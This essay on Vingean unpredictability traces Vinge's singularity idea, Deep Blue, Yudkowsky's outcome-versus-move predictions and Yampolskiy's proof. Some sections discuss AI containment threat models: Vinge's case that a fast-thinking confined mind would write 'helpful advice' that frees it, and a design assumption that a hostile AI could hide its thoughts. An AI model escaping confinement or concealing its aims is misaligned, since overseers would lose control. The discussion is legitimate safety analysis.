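# Vingean unpredictability and the case against trying to outwit a superintelligence

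## Where the idea came from

Vingean unpredictability is the inability to foresee an agent's exact actions because the agent is smarter than the predictor. It is named after Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for thirty years. Around 2000, a few writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence used the idea to argue that we should not stake human survival on foreseeing the moves of a much smarter opponent, because no one can foresee them.

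The opponent they had in mind was a superintelligence, meaning an agent far better than any human at choosing actions that reach its goals, across most domains. This definition doesn't require the agent to be conscious or to resemble a person. A plan to outwit such an agent is a safety scheme that works only if its designers foresee the strategies the agent would use against them. For example, a prison guard who searches parcels for a list of escape tools will miss any tool that nobody thought to list. A wall too high for anyone to climb works even if the guard can't predict how a prisoner would try to climb it.

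### A story nobody could write

In 1962 Vinge was in his last year of high school and wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. The plot called for experiments on chimpanzees before anyone tried the device on the hero. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he described the plot at length to his younger sister, who told him it sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first and put off the one he considered important.

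The result was "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee named Norman Simmons who escapes from an underground government complex by finding passwords in his memory. That memory holds billions of facts, and he can't keep most of them from coming to mind at the wrong moment. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the story, and it appeared four years after Vinge wrote it, according to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024).

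Vinge never wrote the sequel about the amplified human. He once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

A writer can work out what a chimpanzee with an encyclopaedia in its head would do, because the writer is still cleverer than the chimpanzee. A human character with the same advantage would be cleverer than the writer, but any plan the character comes up with is one the writer was able to think of, so it falls short of what the character is supposed to be capable of. Novelists can hide this limit by spending a month on a decision that the character makes in a second, and by arranging for the plan to work. A forecaster who guesses what a superhuman mind will do cannot make the guess come true.

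Vinge extrapolated one technology in a straightforward way and found himself, as he put it, over an abyss. He concluded that anyone who thinks about intelligences greater than our own will meet the same problem. We can't describe a world in which characters that intelligent make the decisions if we can't work out what they would do.

Vernor Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a "singularity" at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982, on a panel with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. The name is an analogy with a black hole, from which only a few kinds of information get out. In an interview with *Lightspeed*, Vinge said that Mark Twain, if brought to the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two, because the consequences of past inventions were surprising but intelligible. Nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish, and Vinge argued that people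 would be as unable to understand the world that followed superhuman intelligence. He put the claim in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*.

A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics accepted everything except the word "unintelligible". He said the future would be perfectly intelligible to anyone whose own intelligence kept increasing with it, and he intended to be one of those people. He was joking, but the correction is valid, because this kind of unpredictability depends on the gap in intelligence between two minds and shrinks as that gap closes.

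Other novelists ran into the same trouble. Isaac Asimov and Frank Herbert had set their epics thousands of years ahead and filled them with recognisable human beings, but by the time Reason published *Superhuman Imagination*, many of the genre's leading writers would not speculate more than twenty years ahead. Vinge used an openly fantastical solution in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). He divided the galaxy into zones and made superhuman intelligence impossible in some of them, so that he could still tell a story there.

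### The 1993 essay

Vinge stated the idea in full in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed several routes: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network that does so together with its users, a computer interface so close that its user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain.

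Part of the argument dates to the 1960s, when the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

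Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" questions in their heads. Vinge also argued that minds running such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals, and that the models people use to think about the future would then stop working. Science-fiction writers were the first to encounter this problem, as "an opaque wall across the future" that kept moving closer to the present.

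Vinge distinguished two ways in which a mind might exceed ours. Weak superhumanity is a mind of human quality that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, though he admitted that it is hard to say what that would be like. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not arrive at any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong kind.

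Vinge's argument about safety, a little surprisingly, uses only the weak kind. He was responding to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his forecasts of molecular manufacturing. Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming soon and posed a threat, but he thought people could hold them behind physical barriers or rules, examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do.

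The captors keep the mind prisoner because they want its answers, so its words must be able to reach them and change what they do. The prisoner has far longer to compose each message than they have to think about it. If it thinks a million times faster than they do, a year of its thought takes about 32 seconds of their time, and a guard's ten-minute break gives it nineteen years. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of its own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version of the essay published in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, shortened this to finding a way to escape. The longer wording is better because it places the danger in the answers the captors want.

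The prisoner in the thought experiment thinks faster than its masters but is no cleverer, so if the argument works, it shows that even a modestly superhuman prisoner could escape. A strongly superhuman one would presumably be harder to hold. But thinking faster does not give the prisoner more data, and the masters control how much it receives. They can also take as long as they like to consider each piece of advice, or decline to act on it. Vinge did not explain how narrow the channel would have to be to keep the prisoner in. He relied on his readers' confidence that they could escape from a house, which is reasonable but may not apply to other kinds of confinement.

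Vinge gave a different kind of answer to Drexler's other proposal, which was to build rules into the mind itself. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a clearly less able machine, and that competition between builders would then favour the unrestrained and more dangerous versions. He did not claim that a superhuman mind would find its way around the rules, and he granted, at least for the sake of discussion, that a sufficiently restricted machine could be safe.

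### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Three years after the essay, a chess match gave the discussion an example that was easy to follow. In Philadelphia in 1996, world champion Garry Kasparov beat Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, four points to two. In May 1997 he played a rematch in Manhattan against an improved version, which examined an average of 200 million positions a second.

*Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) recounts that Kasparov arrived with expectations about how his computer opponent would play. Chess players generally believed that computers handled open, obvious threats well but had no long-term strategy and would fail to answer a roundabout attack built up behind a row of pawns. Players also expected computers to capture any undefended piece at once. Kasparov meant to exploit both weaknesses with an "anticomputer" style. He won the first game easily and remarked that the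 machine had played just as he expected.

In the second game Kasparov offered a pawn as bait. Deep Blue didn't take it and continued its own attack, in the kind of blocked position that was supposed to favour a human. Kasparov, badly shaken, resigned. The next three games were draws. In the sixth he chose an opening he had not used since 1982, probably to avoid positions IBM's team had prepared for. He played a move out of order on his seventh turn and resigned after Deep Blue's nineteenth move, losing the match 3.5 to 2.5.

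Kasparov's preparation was a fairly pure example of a plan to outwit an opponent. It depended on correctly predicting how the machine would choose its moves, and it failed when the prediction was wrong. But the match is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Kasparov lost by a single point. The day after the second game, spectators following on the internet showed that he could have drawn the position he resigned, and he lost the last game through his own mistake. Deep Blue in 1997 was roughly his equal, so the match shows a very strong player misjudging a peer. Writers on AI risk wanted an example with a wider gap in skill, so they often make Kasparov the stronger player, facing an amateur who can be sure of losing without being able to say how.

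Chess also suited them because it has too many possible games to search in full. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the number at around 10<sup>120</sup>, and no computer will ever list them all. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 363,000 possible orders of play, which a machine checking 200 million a second would get through in about two thousandths of a second. A player who knows the best replies cannot lose, however clever the opponent. A setting with too many possible strategies to list or search in full is called a rich domain. Chess and the real world are both rich domains, and a cleverer player has room to find something the other side has missed only in a domain of this kind.

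### The Friendly AI project

The year after the match, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, which he felt had escaped close examination, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Vinge was used to hearing doubts that anyone could build a machine of human intelligence, but this group mostly attacked the opaque wall. Hanson himself objected that a creature with human-level cognition, unlike a goldfish, could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly.

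Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against this. He made a weaker claim instead, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before it, though he said he still leaned intuitively towards the strong version. He also said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly. In *Singularity*, a message to the email discussion that followed, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". But nine years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) again said that events beyond the Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

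Vinge seems never to have settled on one of the two claims, which have very different implications for safety. Preparing for a world with superhuman minds is pointless if nothing at all can be known about it. If such minds are only harder to understand, it makes sense to ask what people can still know about them. The writers who took up Vinge's idea answered that people can know the outcome even when they can't know the moves.

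The most important of those writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among Hanson's thirteen. He was a self-taught American programmer, still in his teens, who wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible. He believed at the time that a superintelligence could work out what is worth wanting better than people could, and that programmers would only do damage by imposing goals on it. Vinge replied that this view resonated strongly with him emotionally and that he distrusted it for that reason, because many persuasive ideologies, true or false, have paired "it is good" with "it is inevitable".

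In 2000 Yudkowsky and the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Its original purpose was to bring about superintelligence. Yudkowsky's view of goals soon changed, and in 2001 the institute published his book-length *Creating Friendly AI*, about how to build a mind that would be benevolent and stay that way.

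"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for an AI built so that it wants what is good for people. He capitalized "Friendly" because it was a technical term that referred to the AI's goals, not its manners. A plan to outwit an AI assumes that its goals conflict with ours. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid creating such an AI, and in the same book he rejected safeguards designed on the assumption that there would be one.

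## What can and cannot be predicted about a smarter agent

Yudkowsky took a more definite position than Vinge. He held that a person cannot foresee each move of a smarter agent, but can often foresee the outcome if they know what the agent wants. A short argument about copying supports the first claim. The second claim is stranger, because people normally predict an outcome by working out the steps that lead to it.

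### The copying argument

If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could make the same moves yourself and play at least as well as Deep Blue. So if Deep Blue plays better than you, you can't predict all its moves.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. This excludes games as simple as noughts and crosses. Programmers who write a chess program that plays better than they do therefore cannot predict its exact moves. Likewise, an AI that designs a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Reasoning under that limit is called Vingean reflection.

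A reader of the entry objected that people could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but a person who worked through one position a second, without sleep, would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of Deep Blue's search. That person could also play as well as Deep Blue, given about 45,000 years for a game of forty moves, so anyone who can predict its moves this way can still play at its level. The argument rules out predicting the moves by your own thinking in time to use them. Arbital allows for the exception with the phrase "without machine aid", since someone with a second copy of the machine can run it on a position and see what it plays.

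The argument also assumes that the predictor can carry out the moves. A spectator can predict that a champion sprinter will run 100 metres in under ten seconds and still be unable to do it. Chess meets this assumption because anyone can move a piece, and all the skill lies in choosing the move. The definition of superintelligence used here is also about choosing actions, so the argument applies to it. The argument is weaker where an agent's advantage comes from strength, speed or equipment.

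Predicting a player's exact moves is harder than playing as well as that player. Two equally strong players overlook different things, so neither can foresee all of the other's moves, as Kasparov found when Deep Blue did not capture his pawn. Yudkowsky observed that he would need to be superhuman to predict an opponent's exact moves, since he would have to reproduce the opponent's thinking, including the mistakes.

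Partial prediction is much easier. Yudkowsky, who described himself as a very weak player who played perhaps two games a year, could still guess that Kasparov would be more likely to open by advancing the pawn in front of his king than the one in front of his king's knight. He could also guess that Kasparov would not allow checkmate on the next move if he could avoid it, and would probably not leave his queen where an opponent could take it. Yudkowsky was less sure about the queen, because Kasparov might have a reason for the sacrifice that a weak player would miss. The copying argument is compatible with all of these predictions and many others like them.

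An agent can also be unpredictable without being clever. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, repeats the copying argument for chess programs but also describes other causes of unpredictability. General AI systems learn many tasks from their training data, which makes their behaviour hard to foresee, and they can give different outputs for the same input because their designers build in randomness. A program may also surprise people by searching among strategies that humans rarely consider, even if it is worse than they are overall. Surprise alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent is smarter than the person it surprises.

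### Knowing the end without the steps

If you can't predict Kasparov's moves, what are you claiming when you call him a great player? *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the question harder by giving Kasparov a strong opponent, "Mr. G", who is a grandmaster but not a candidate for world champion. Yudkowsky could not tell the two apart by their moves. To predict what either would play in a given position, he could only look for the best move he could find himself, so he would give the same answer for both.

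Yudkowsky believed that Kasparov was the better player, so he expected the game to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov, including any position in which Mr. G resigned. This prediction is vague because it covers a vast number of possible final positions without indicating which one will occur, but it would be wrong if Mr. G won or the game was a draw. The more strongly Yudkowsky believed that Kasparov was better, the more probability he put on a win for Kasparov.

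He then described a visit to an unfamiliar city, where a local friend drives him to the airport. At each junction he doesn't know whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. But he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of the city and took a different route.

Most methods of predicting an outcome also let you predict the steps that lead to it. To find out where a planet will be, you can start from the present positions of the large bodies in the Solar System and calculate forward step by step. Sometimes you can skip the steps. If a coin shows heads and someone turns it over once a minute, you know that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining a hundred turns. But you can use the same rule to work out what it will show after thirty-seven minutes. The passenger can predict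 where the car will end up without being able to predict which way it will turn at the next junction, or even knowing where the trip starts.

The passenger does need to know that the friend driving him wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get to the airport, and knows the city. He can be sure that the friend knows the city without knowing any of the streets himself.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the outcome. As a chess program improves, for example, people become less able to guess its next move and more certain that it will win.

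The trip to the airport is a slightly misleading example of this. The passenger can't foresee his friend's turns because he lacks a map, and with one he could probably predict most of them. The friend needn't be any cleverer than he is. A weaker player facing Kasparov can already see the whole board, so a lack of information doesn't explain why he can't predict Kasparov's moves.

### The same forecast for an expert and a fool

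A forecast of every move does not necessarily include a forecast of the result. Yudkowsky gave an example in a post of 24 October 2008. Suppose someone shows him chess positions and asks what Kasparov would play in each. He assigns probabilities to the moves, higher for those that look sensible and lower for those that look suicidal. A computer then plays chess by choosing moves at random with those probabilities. He called this player RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov".

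In any position, Yudkowsky's forecast for RYK's next move is the same as his forecast for Kasparov's. Yet he expects to beat RYK easily and to lose badly to Kasparov.

A smaller game shows how this can happen. On each of its ten turns, the player chooses one of four options, exactly one of which is good. A player needs at least eight good choices to win. The expert always recognizes and chooses the good option, but you cannot tell which one it is.

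If you have no information about which of four options an expert will choose, you give each a 25% chance. A second player chooses at random using your percentages, so you also give each of that player's options a 25% chance. Your predictions for the two players are identical on every turn.

The expert wins every time. The random player can go through the ten turns in 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, equally likely ways. Of these, 405 contain exactly eight good choices, 30 contain nine and one contains ten. That makes 436 winning sequences, so the random player wins about one game in 2,400.

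The forecasts are the same because they cover only which option the player will choose, while the result depends on whether that option is the good one. Each turn has sixteen possible combinations of a chosen option and a good option, and the two match in four of them. For the random player, all sixteen are equally likely, so the choice is good a quarter of the time. For the expert, the four matching combinations have a 25% chance each and the other twelve never happen. For both players, the chances of choosing any given option add up to 25% across the four possible good options.

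Both forecasts are also perfectly calibrated. Calibration means that events you give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and likewise for other probabilities. This is a low standard. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, anyone can meet it by giving each move a 1 in 37 chance, since he will play exactly one of them. Yudkowsky contrasted calibration with discrimination, the ability to separate what will happen from what won't. A person who is 90% sure of ten answers and gets nine right is as well calibrated as someone who is 80% sure and gets eight right, but the first person knows more.

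In the small game the good option is hidden from you, but in chess both players know the rules and the position, which together determine whether a move is good. A logically omniscient reasoner, meaning one that knows every logical consequence of what it knows, would see which moves were winning. It would be unsure about a perfect player's choice only if several moves were equally good. *Vingean Agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that Vingean agency disappears when agents are analysed from a logically omniscient perspective. The gap between foreseeing moves and foreseeing results exists only for reasoners who can't work everything out, which includes all real ones.

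The gap also closes gradually as the forecaster learns more. Suppose that on each turn of the small game you can rule out some of the bad options, and the random player draws from your improved forecast:

| Bad options you can rule out each turn | Your forecast for each remaining option | Games the random player wins | Games the expert wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.04% | 100% |
| One | 33% | 0.34% | 100% |
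| Two | 50% | 5.5% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row you can foresee every choice the expert makes, so, as in the copying argument, the player built from your forecasts is as good as the expert. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar point by imagining a player that chooses moves at random, as RYK does, but from Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves. The reader expected this player to easily beat both Yudkowsky and RYK. RYK plays badly because its forecaster knows little about chess.

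Another reader suggested a different explanation. RYK draws each move separately, so it might start one sensible plan and then switch to another, with each move undoing the last. A third replied that most chess programs of the time also kept no strategy between moves, and still played very well. A strong program can start afresh on each turn because it looks far enough ahead. RYK may lose some games by switching plans, but the small game involves no plans and the random player still loses almost every time.

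RYK, which picks its moves at random from Yudkowsky's forecast of Kasparov's moves, is even worse at chess than Yudkowsky himself. He would always play the best move he could see, and RYK plays it only some of the time. The difference can be large. Suppose a game lasts ten turns and you need at least eight good choices to win. Each turn has four options, one of them good, and your favourite has a 70% chance of being the good one, while the other three have 10% each. If you always choose your favourite, you win about 38% of games. A player that chooses at random from your forecast makes a good choice only 52% of the time and wins about 7% of games.

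Yudkowsky is pleased when RYK makes a move he thought very unlikely, because the move is probably a blunder, but when Kasparov makes the same move, Yudkowsky assumes that Kasparov has seen something he missed. Yudkowsky wrote that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose.

That last claim holds only if the opponent rarely makes mistakes, and even Kasparov sometimes blundered. Suppose the expert in the small game chooses wrongly on one turn in twenty, picking one of the three bad options at random. If the expert chooses an option that you thought had a 10% chance of being good, it is now about 86% likely to be good. If you had given it only a 1% chance, it is now about 37% likely to be good, so a mistake is more likely. Unless the opponent is much more reliable than this, an extremely surprising move is reassuring because it suggests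 a blunder.

### What ratings can predict

Chess players have a standard way of forecasting results without forecasting moves. The rating system devised by Arpad Elo gives each player a number based on past results, and the difference between two players' numbers, the Elo gap, fixes the expected score between them:

E = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−gap/400</sup>)

E is the stronger player's expected score per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. E is 0.5 when the players' ratings are equal, 0.91 when the gap is 400 rating points, and 0.99 when it is 800. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so the weaker player's expected score shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

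The case of Kasparov and Mr. G fits this formula well. The Independent's *Games* column reported on a contest between Kasparov, then rated just over 2800, and four members of the Israeli national team, whose ratings averaged just over 2600. It said a 200-point gap predicts a score of roughly 75% for the stronger player, and the formula gives 76%. A beginner who couldn't tell the players' moves apart could still make that forecast from their ratings.

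The rating formula illustrates Vingean uncertainty well because it contains nothing about how either player chooses moves. Confidence in its predictions comes from past games, which the ratings summarise. Testers can estimate a chess engine's lead over human players from its results, but an agent that has never competed with people has no rating. Confidence that such an agent would win has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of its design or of what it can do in other tasks.

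### Pinballs and thermostats

Two of the comments on *Belief in Intelligence* questioned whether being able to predict an outcome, but not the steps leading to it, has much to do with intelligence. In the first, Nominull gave the example of pinball and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Nobody can easily calculate the ball's path through the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom.

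One reader pointed out in reply that gravity does not make water flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later, whereas a chess player will give up a piece now for a better position in ten moves. Another reader gave a more useful answer. If you know the chance of the ball bouncing left or right at each bumper, you can work out that it will reach the bottom without thinking about where it is heading. But your own probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves aren't enough to work out that he will win. You also have to know that he is trying to.

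RYK provides a way to test this. If you replace the pinball with a device that bounces at random, using the correct probability at each bumper, the device will still end up in the hole. But if you replace Kasparov with a device that picks moves at random, using your probability for each move, the expected result is reversed.

The two predictions also differ in how much they rule out. Almost every path through a pinball machine ends in the same hole, so predicting that the ball will get there rules out very little. In the small game, only 436 of more than a million sequences win, and you can be sure that the expert will produce one of them, which rules out all the others. One of the readers made this point about physical processes that increase disorder, where being 99.9999% sure of an outcome that covers 99.9999% of the possibilities amounts to knowing nothing.

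The second objection is stronger. A commenter called Richard wrote that there was nothing strange about these predictions, because the same kind can be made about every control system. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat keeps bringing the temperature back to 20°C. Similarly, a driver who finds a road closed takes another road. Richard argued that we can know the result without knowing the actions because the system selects its actions to produce the result.

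He also doubted that calculating forward was the normal way to predict anything. He said that astronomers fit an orbit to their observations and then correct it for the pull of other planets, which gives them a future position without calculating all the positions in between. Another reader answered that Richard was making Yudkowsky's own point. Richard replied that his point also covered unintelligent systems, such as thermostats.

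Richard was right that predicting an outcome without predicting the actions requires only something that corrects for disturbances, and a metal strip that bends with the temperature is enough. Yudkowsky had already extended the idea beyond intelligence to "optimization processes", in which he included natural selection, but he still presented this kind of prediction as more remarkable than it is.

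But Richard couldn't predict the thermostat only because he didn't know what the weather would be. Given the outside temperature and the number of guests, he could have predicted each switch of the heating with a simple rule. A weak chess player who knows the rules, the full position and the opponent's goal still can't predict a stronger opponent's moves, because that would require better thinking than the weak player is capable of. The unpredictability that remains when the facts are known does depend on a gap in intelligence. Confidence about the outcome comes from the same familiar source in both cases.

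The thermostat also shows how such a prediction can fail. A heater that is too small for the house will not keep the room at 20°C on a very cold night, however promptly the thermostat switches it on. A system that selects actions to produce a result will still fail if none of the available actions can produce it.

### When the outcome is predictable

This kind of prediction requires knowing the agent's goal. If Kasparov has decided to let a child beat him, his skill makes him more likely to lose. If you have no idea what he wants, you can predict only that he will probably get it. This condition is easy to overlook in chess because the rules supply the goal. Outside games, people may know an agent's goal only in terms such as "make the world better", which are too vague to predict most of the outcome from.

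We can infer some things about an agent without knowing its goal. Suppose explorers found a huge alien machine containing metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that the pipes were made of hard metal to keep their shape and that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy is useful for many purposes, so an intelligent agent is likely to gather it whatever its final goal is. This tendency to seek the same means for different ends is called instrumental convergence. It helps us predict what resources an agent will gather, but is much less help in predicting the world the agent will create.

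The agent must also be skilled enough to achieve the goal despite whatever stands in its way. Being smarter than a human does not guarantee this. A 200-point Elo lead makes Kasparov a clear favourite against a grandmaster, but the grandmaster still scores about a quarter of the points, and no lead would let a player checkmate an opponent who declined to play. The skill needed depends on the task and on the other side's resources, and nobody has a formula like Elo's for a superintelligence in the real world.

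The third requirement is a rich domain, such as chess. The outcome of noughts and crosses between careful players is also predictable, but only because they always draw, however intelligent they are. A rich domain offers more options, which makes a smarter agent's moves harder to predict and its success more likely.

A prediction that meets all three requirements may still be very general. Someone can predict that Kasparov will win without knowing whether he will take twenty moves or eighty, and passengers can know that they will reach the airport without knowing whether the car will pass the hospital. Confidence about the outcome will not help you if you care about one of the steps along the way.

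### The claim that nothing can be foreseen

Some writers go further than Yudkowsky and treat a smarter agent as unpredictable altogether. The most formal argument they can point to comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on the limits of AI safety. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, set out to prove that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction, which means that he assumes the opposite and derives something impossible:

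1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Someone who makes the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

This is the copying argument in the form of a proof, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats it. The third step works only if the first assumes that the person can predict every decision, because someone who matches a superintelligence on most decisions might still do far worse on the rest. The proof therefore shows that the person will fail to predict at least one decision, but not that they will fail to predict most of them.

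In the small game, if you can foresee seven of the expert's ten choices and have to guess the other three, you need one correct guess to win, so you win about 58% of games. If you can foresee only six, you win about 26%. In both cases you predict most of the expert's choices but remain the weaker player, because the expert always wins.

The proof also doesn't identify which decisions people will fail to predict. They could be trivial, or they could be the ones that matter most. A person could correctly predict that an AI would refuse to delete a file and be wrong about every sentence it wrote that day. A person could also predict every sentence and be wrong about the file, which would be much more worrying. Yampolskiy himself accepts the narrower reading. He says his result allows statistical prediction that is better than chance, and later in the paper he writes that a lower intelligence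 cannot accurately predict "all decisions" of a higher one.

His examples fit Yudkowsky's position better than the stronger one. He notes that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself to play several board games, did not know what their programs would do on each turn, but they could predict that the programs would try to win, and the programs did win.

Unpredictability and cognitive uncontainability are different properties, though Yampolskiy also treats them as synonyms. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't imagine all of its options. In the strong form, they wouldn't recognise the winning option even if shown it. In the small game, you can list every option in advance and still not know which one the expert will choose. The proof doesn't cover options that nobody has imagined.

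He concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe, though people can still make it safer. The proof doesn't establish that complete safety is impossible, because a system's safety doesn't always depend on foreseeing every decision it makes. *Keep the Future Human* observes that a top chess program makes moves no human could predict and generally does nothing except play chess. Its owners can be sure it won't empty their bank accounts even though they can't predict its moves. This example doesn't settle whether anyone could be similarly confident about a superintelligence.

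Yampolskiy mentions two results from computing that might appear to lend further support to the stronger view, but neither is about intelligence, and both apply to some very simple programs. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. People can still prove things about particular programs, and often do. Computational irreducibility, an idea of the physicist Stephen Wolfram, means that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them.

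The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some irreducible processes are predictable at a coarser level. They studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and constructed simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the small-scale details. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a similar recommendation for AI systems meant to produce something new, which is to predict indicators such as performance and safety rather than everything the system will do. This is good advice for systems that people can test repeatedly, but it is harder to follow when the first serious failure might leave no chance to test again.

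People can also predict what an agent will not do by learning what is impossible. The physicist Michael Nielsen, one of the thirteen people who answered Hanson's invitation in 1998, replied to Vinge that a prediction can be useful without being certain, for instance by judging some futures more likely than others or ruling out a few. His example was quantum cloning. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can make perfect copies of unknown quantum states, using facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. If quantum mechanics is correct, a superintelligence can't build such a device either. The limit holds for any agent, so we can make this prediction without knowing the agent's plans. But knowing this limit does little to help us predict who would control the world.

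Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist who also contributed to the 1998 discussion, was more concerned about how Vinge's idea affected other people. He distinguished three meanings of the singularity: a transformation of humanity into something unknowable, the point at which progress begins to slow, and a horizon beyond which people can't make predictions. He thought the first was the most dangerous, because many discussions of it stopped once someone said that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards. He compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry by saying "It is the Will of God". He also thought it encouraged helplessness. Hanson had noticed the same habit among Vinge's admirers, some of whom rebuked people for even attempting an analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them.

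Sandberg's complaint doesn't prove that anything is predictable, and there might be a limit to what people can foresee, however unwelcome. But trying to predict beyond that limit and failing does little harm, while if everyone declares the future unknowable, nobody will find out which parts can be known.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the thirteen, made the most important objection. He pointed out that total unpredictability is a very strong claim, since it means that people know little about the world after superintelligence and can't find out more. If they believed this, they would have no reason to try to bring about a good outcome, because they could not predict how their actions now would affect it.

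Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent agents competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour. He suggested that the future might follow one of a few "tracks", each corresponding to a set of values that the creators of the first superintelligence might plausibly have. Each track would lead to a world arranged to satisfy those values as fully as possible. Someone who knew the values would then know roughly where the world was going, but might still find it hard to calculate what that world would contain.

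The last of these ideas is Vingean uncertainty on a very large scale, and it has the same weak point, because most of the prediction depends on knowing what the superintelligence wants. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake, but he didn't show that such a mistake was unlikely.

His objection to total unpredictability doesn't depend on any of those forecasts, and it applies to pessimists as much as to optimists. The claim that people would lose to a hostile superintelligence is itself a prediction, and nobody could justify it if nothing about a smarter agent could be predicted.

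## The case for rejecting plans to outwit

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued for caution without first proving that people would lose to a hostile superintelligence. He told designers to assume that nobody can restrain an AI by force, and he called this assumption "conservative" in the engineering sense.

### A bridge built for tanks

To be cautious, someone forecasting the income from a toll bridge can assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge can assume ten times as much as expected, most of it fifteen-ton lorries. The assumptions contradict each other, but each guards against the mistake that would hurt that person most.

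Yudkowsky argued that being cautious means making different assumptions when forecasting AI than when designing it. A cautious forecaster assumes that an AI will improve slowly, need human help, depend on the existing economy and be something people can unplug. A cautious designer assumes that it will reach superintelligence within weeks or hours and have its own advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. The designer also assumes that even one irreversible mistake is too many, and that an AI trying to hide hostile thoughts would probably succeed.

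An AI that stays benevolent when it has nanotechnology will probably be safe in charge of traffic lights, just as a bridge built for tanks can carry a minivan, but the reverse may not hold. Yudkowsky also made a rough calculation: a traffic-control AI endangers a few million people and a superintelligence endangers billions, so a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence should count as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. He didn't fully accept calculations of this kind, but he thought designers should weigh the stakes as well as the odds.

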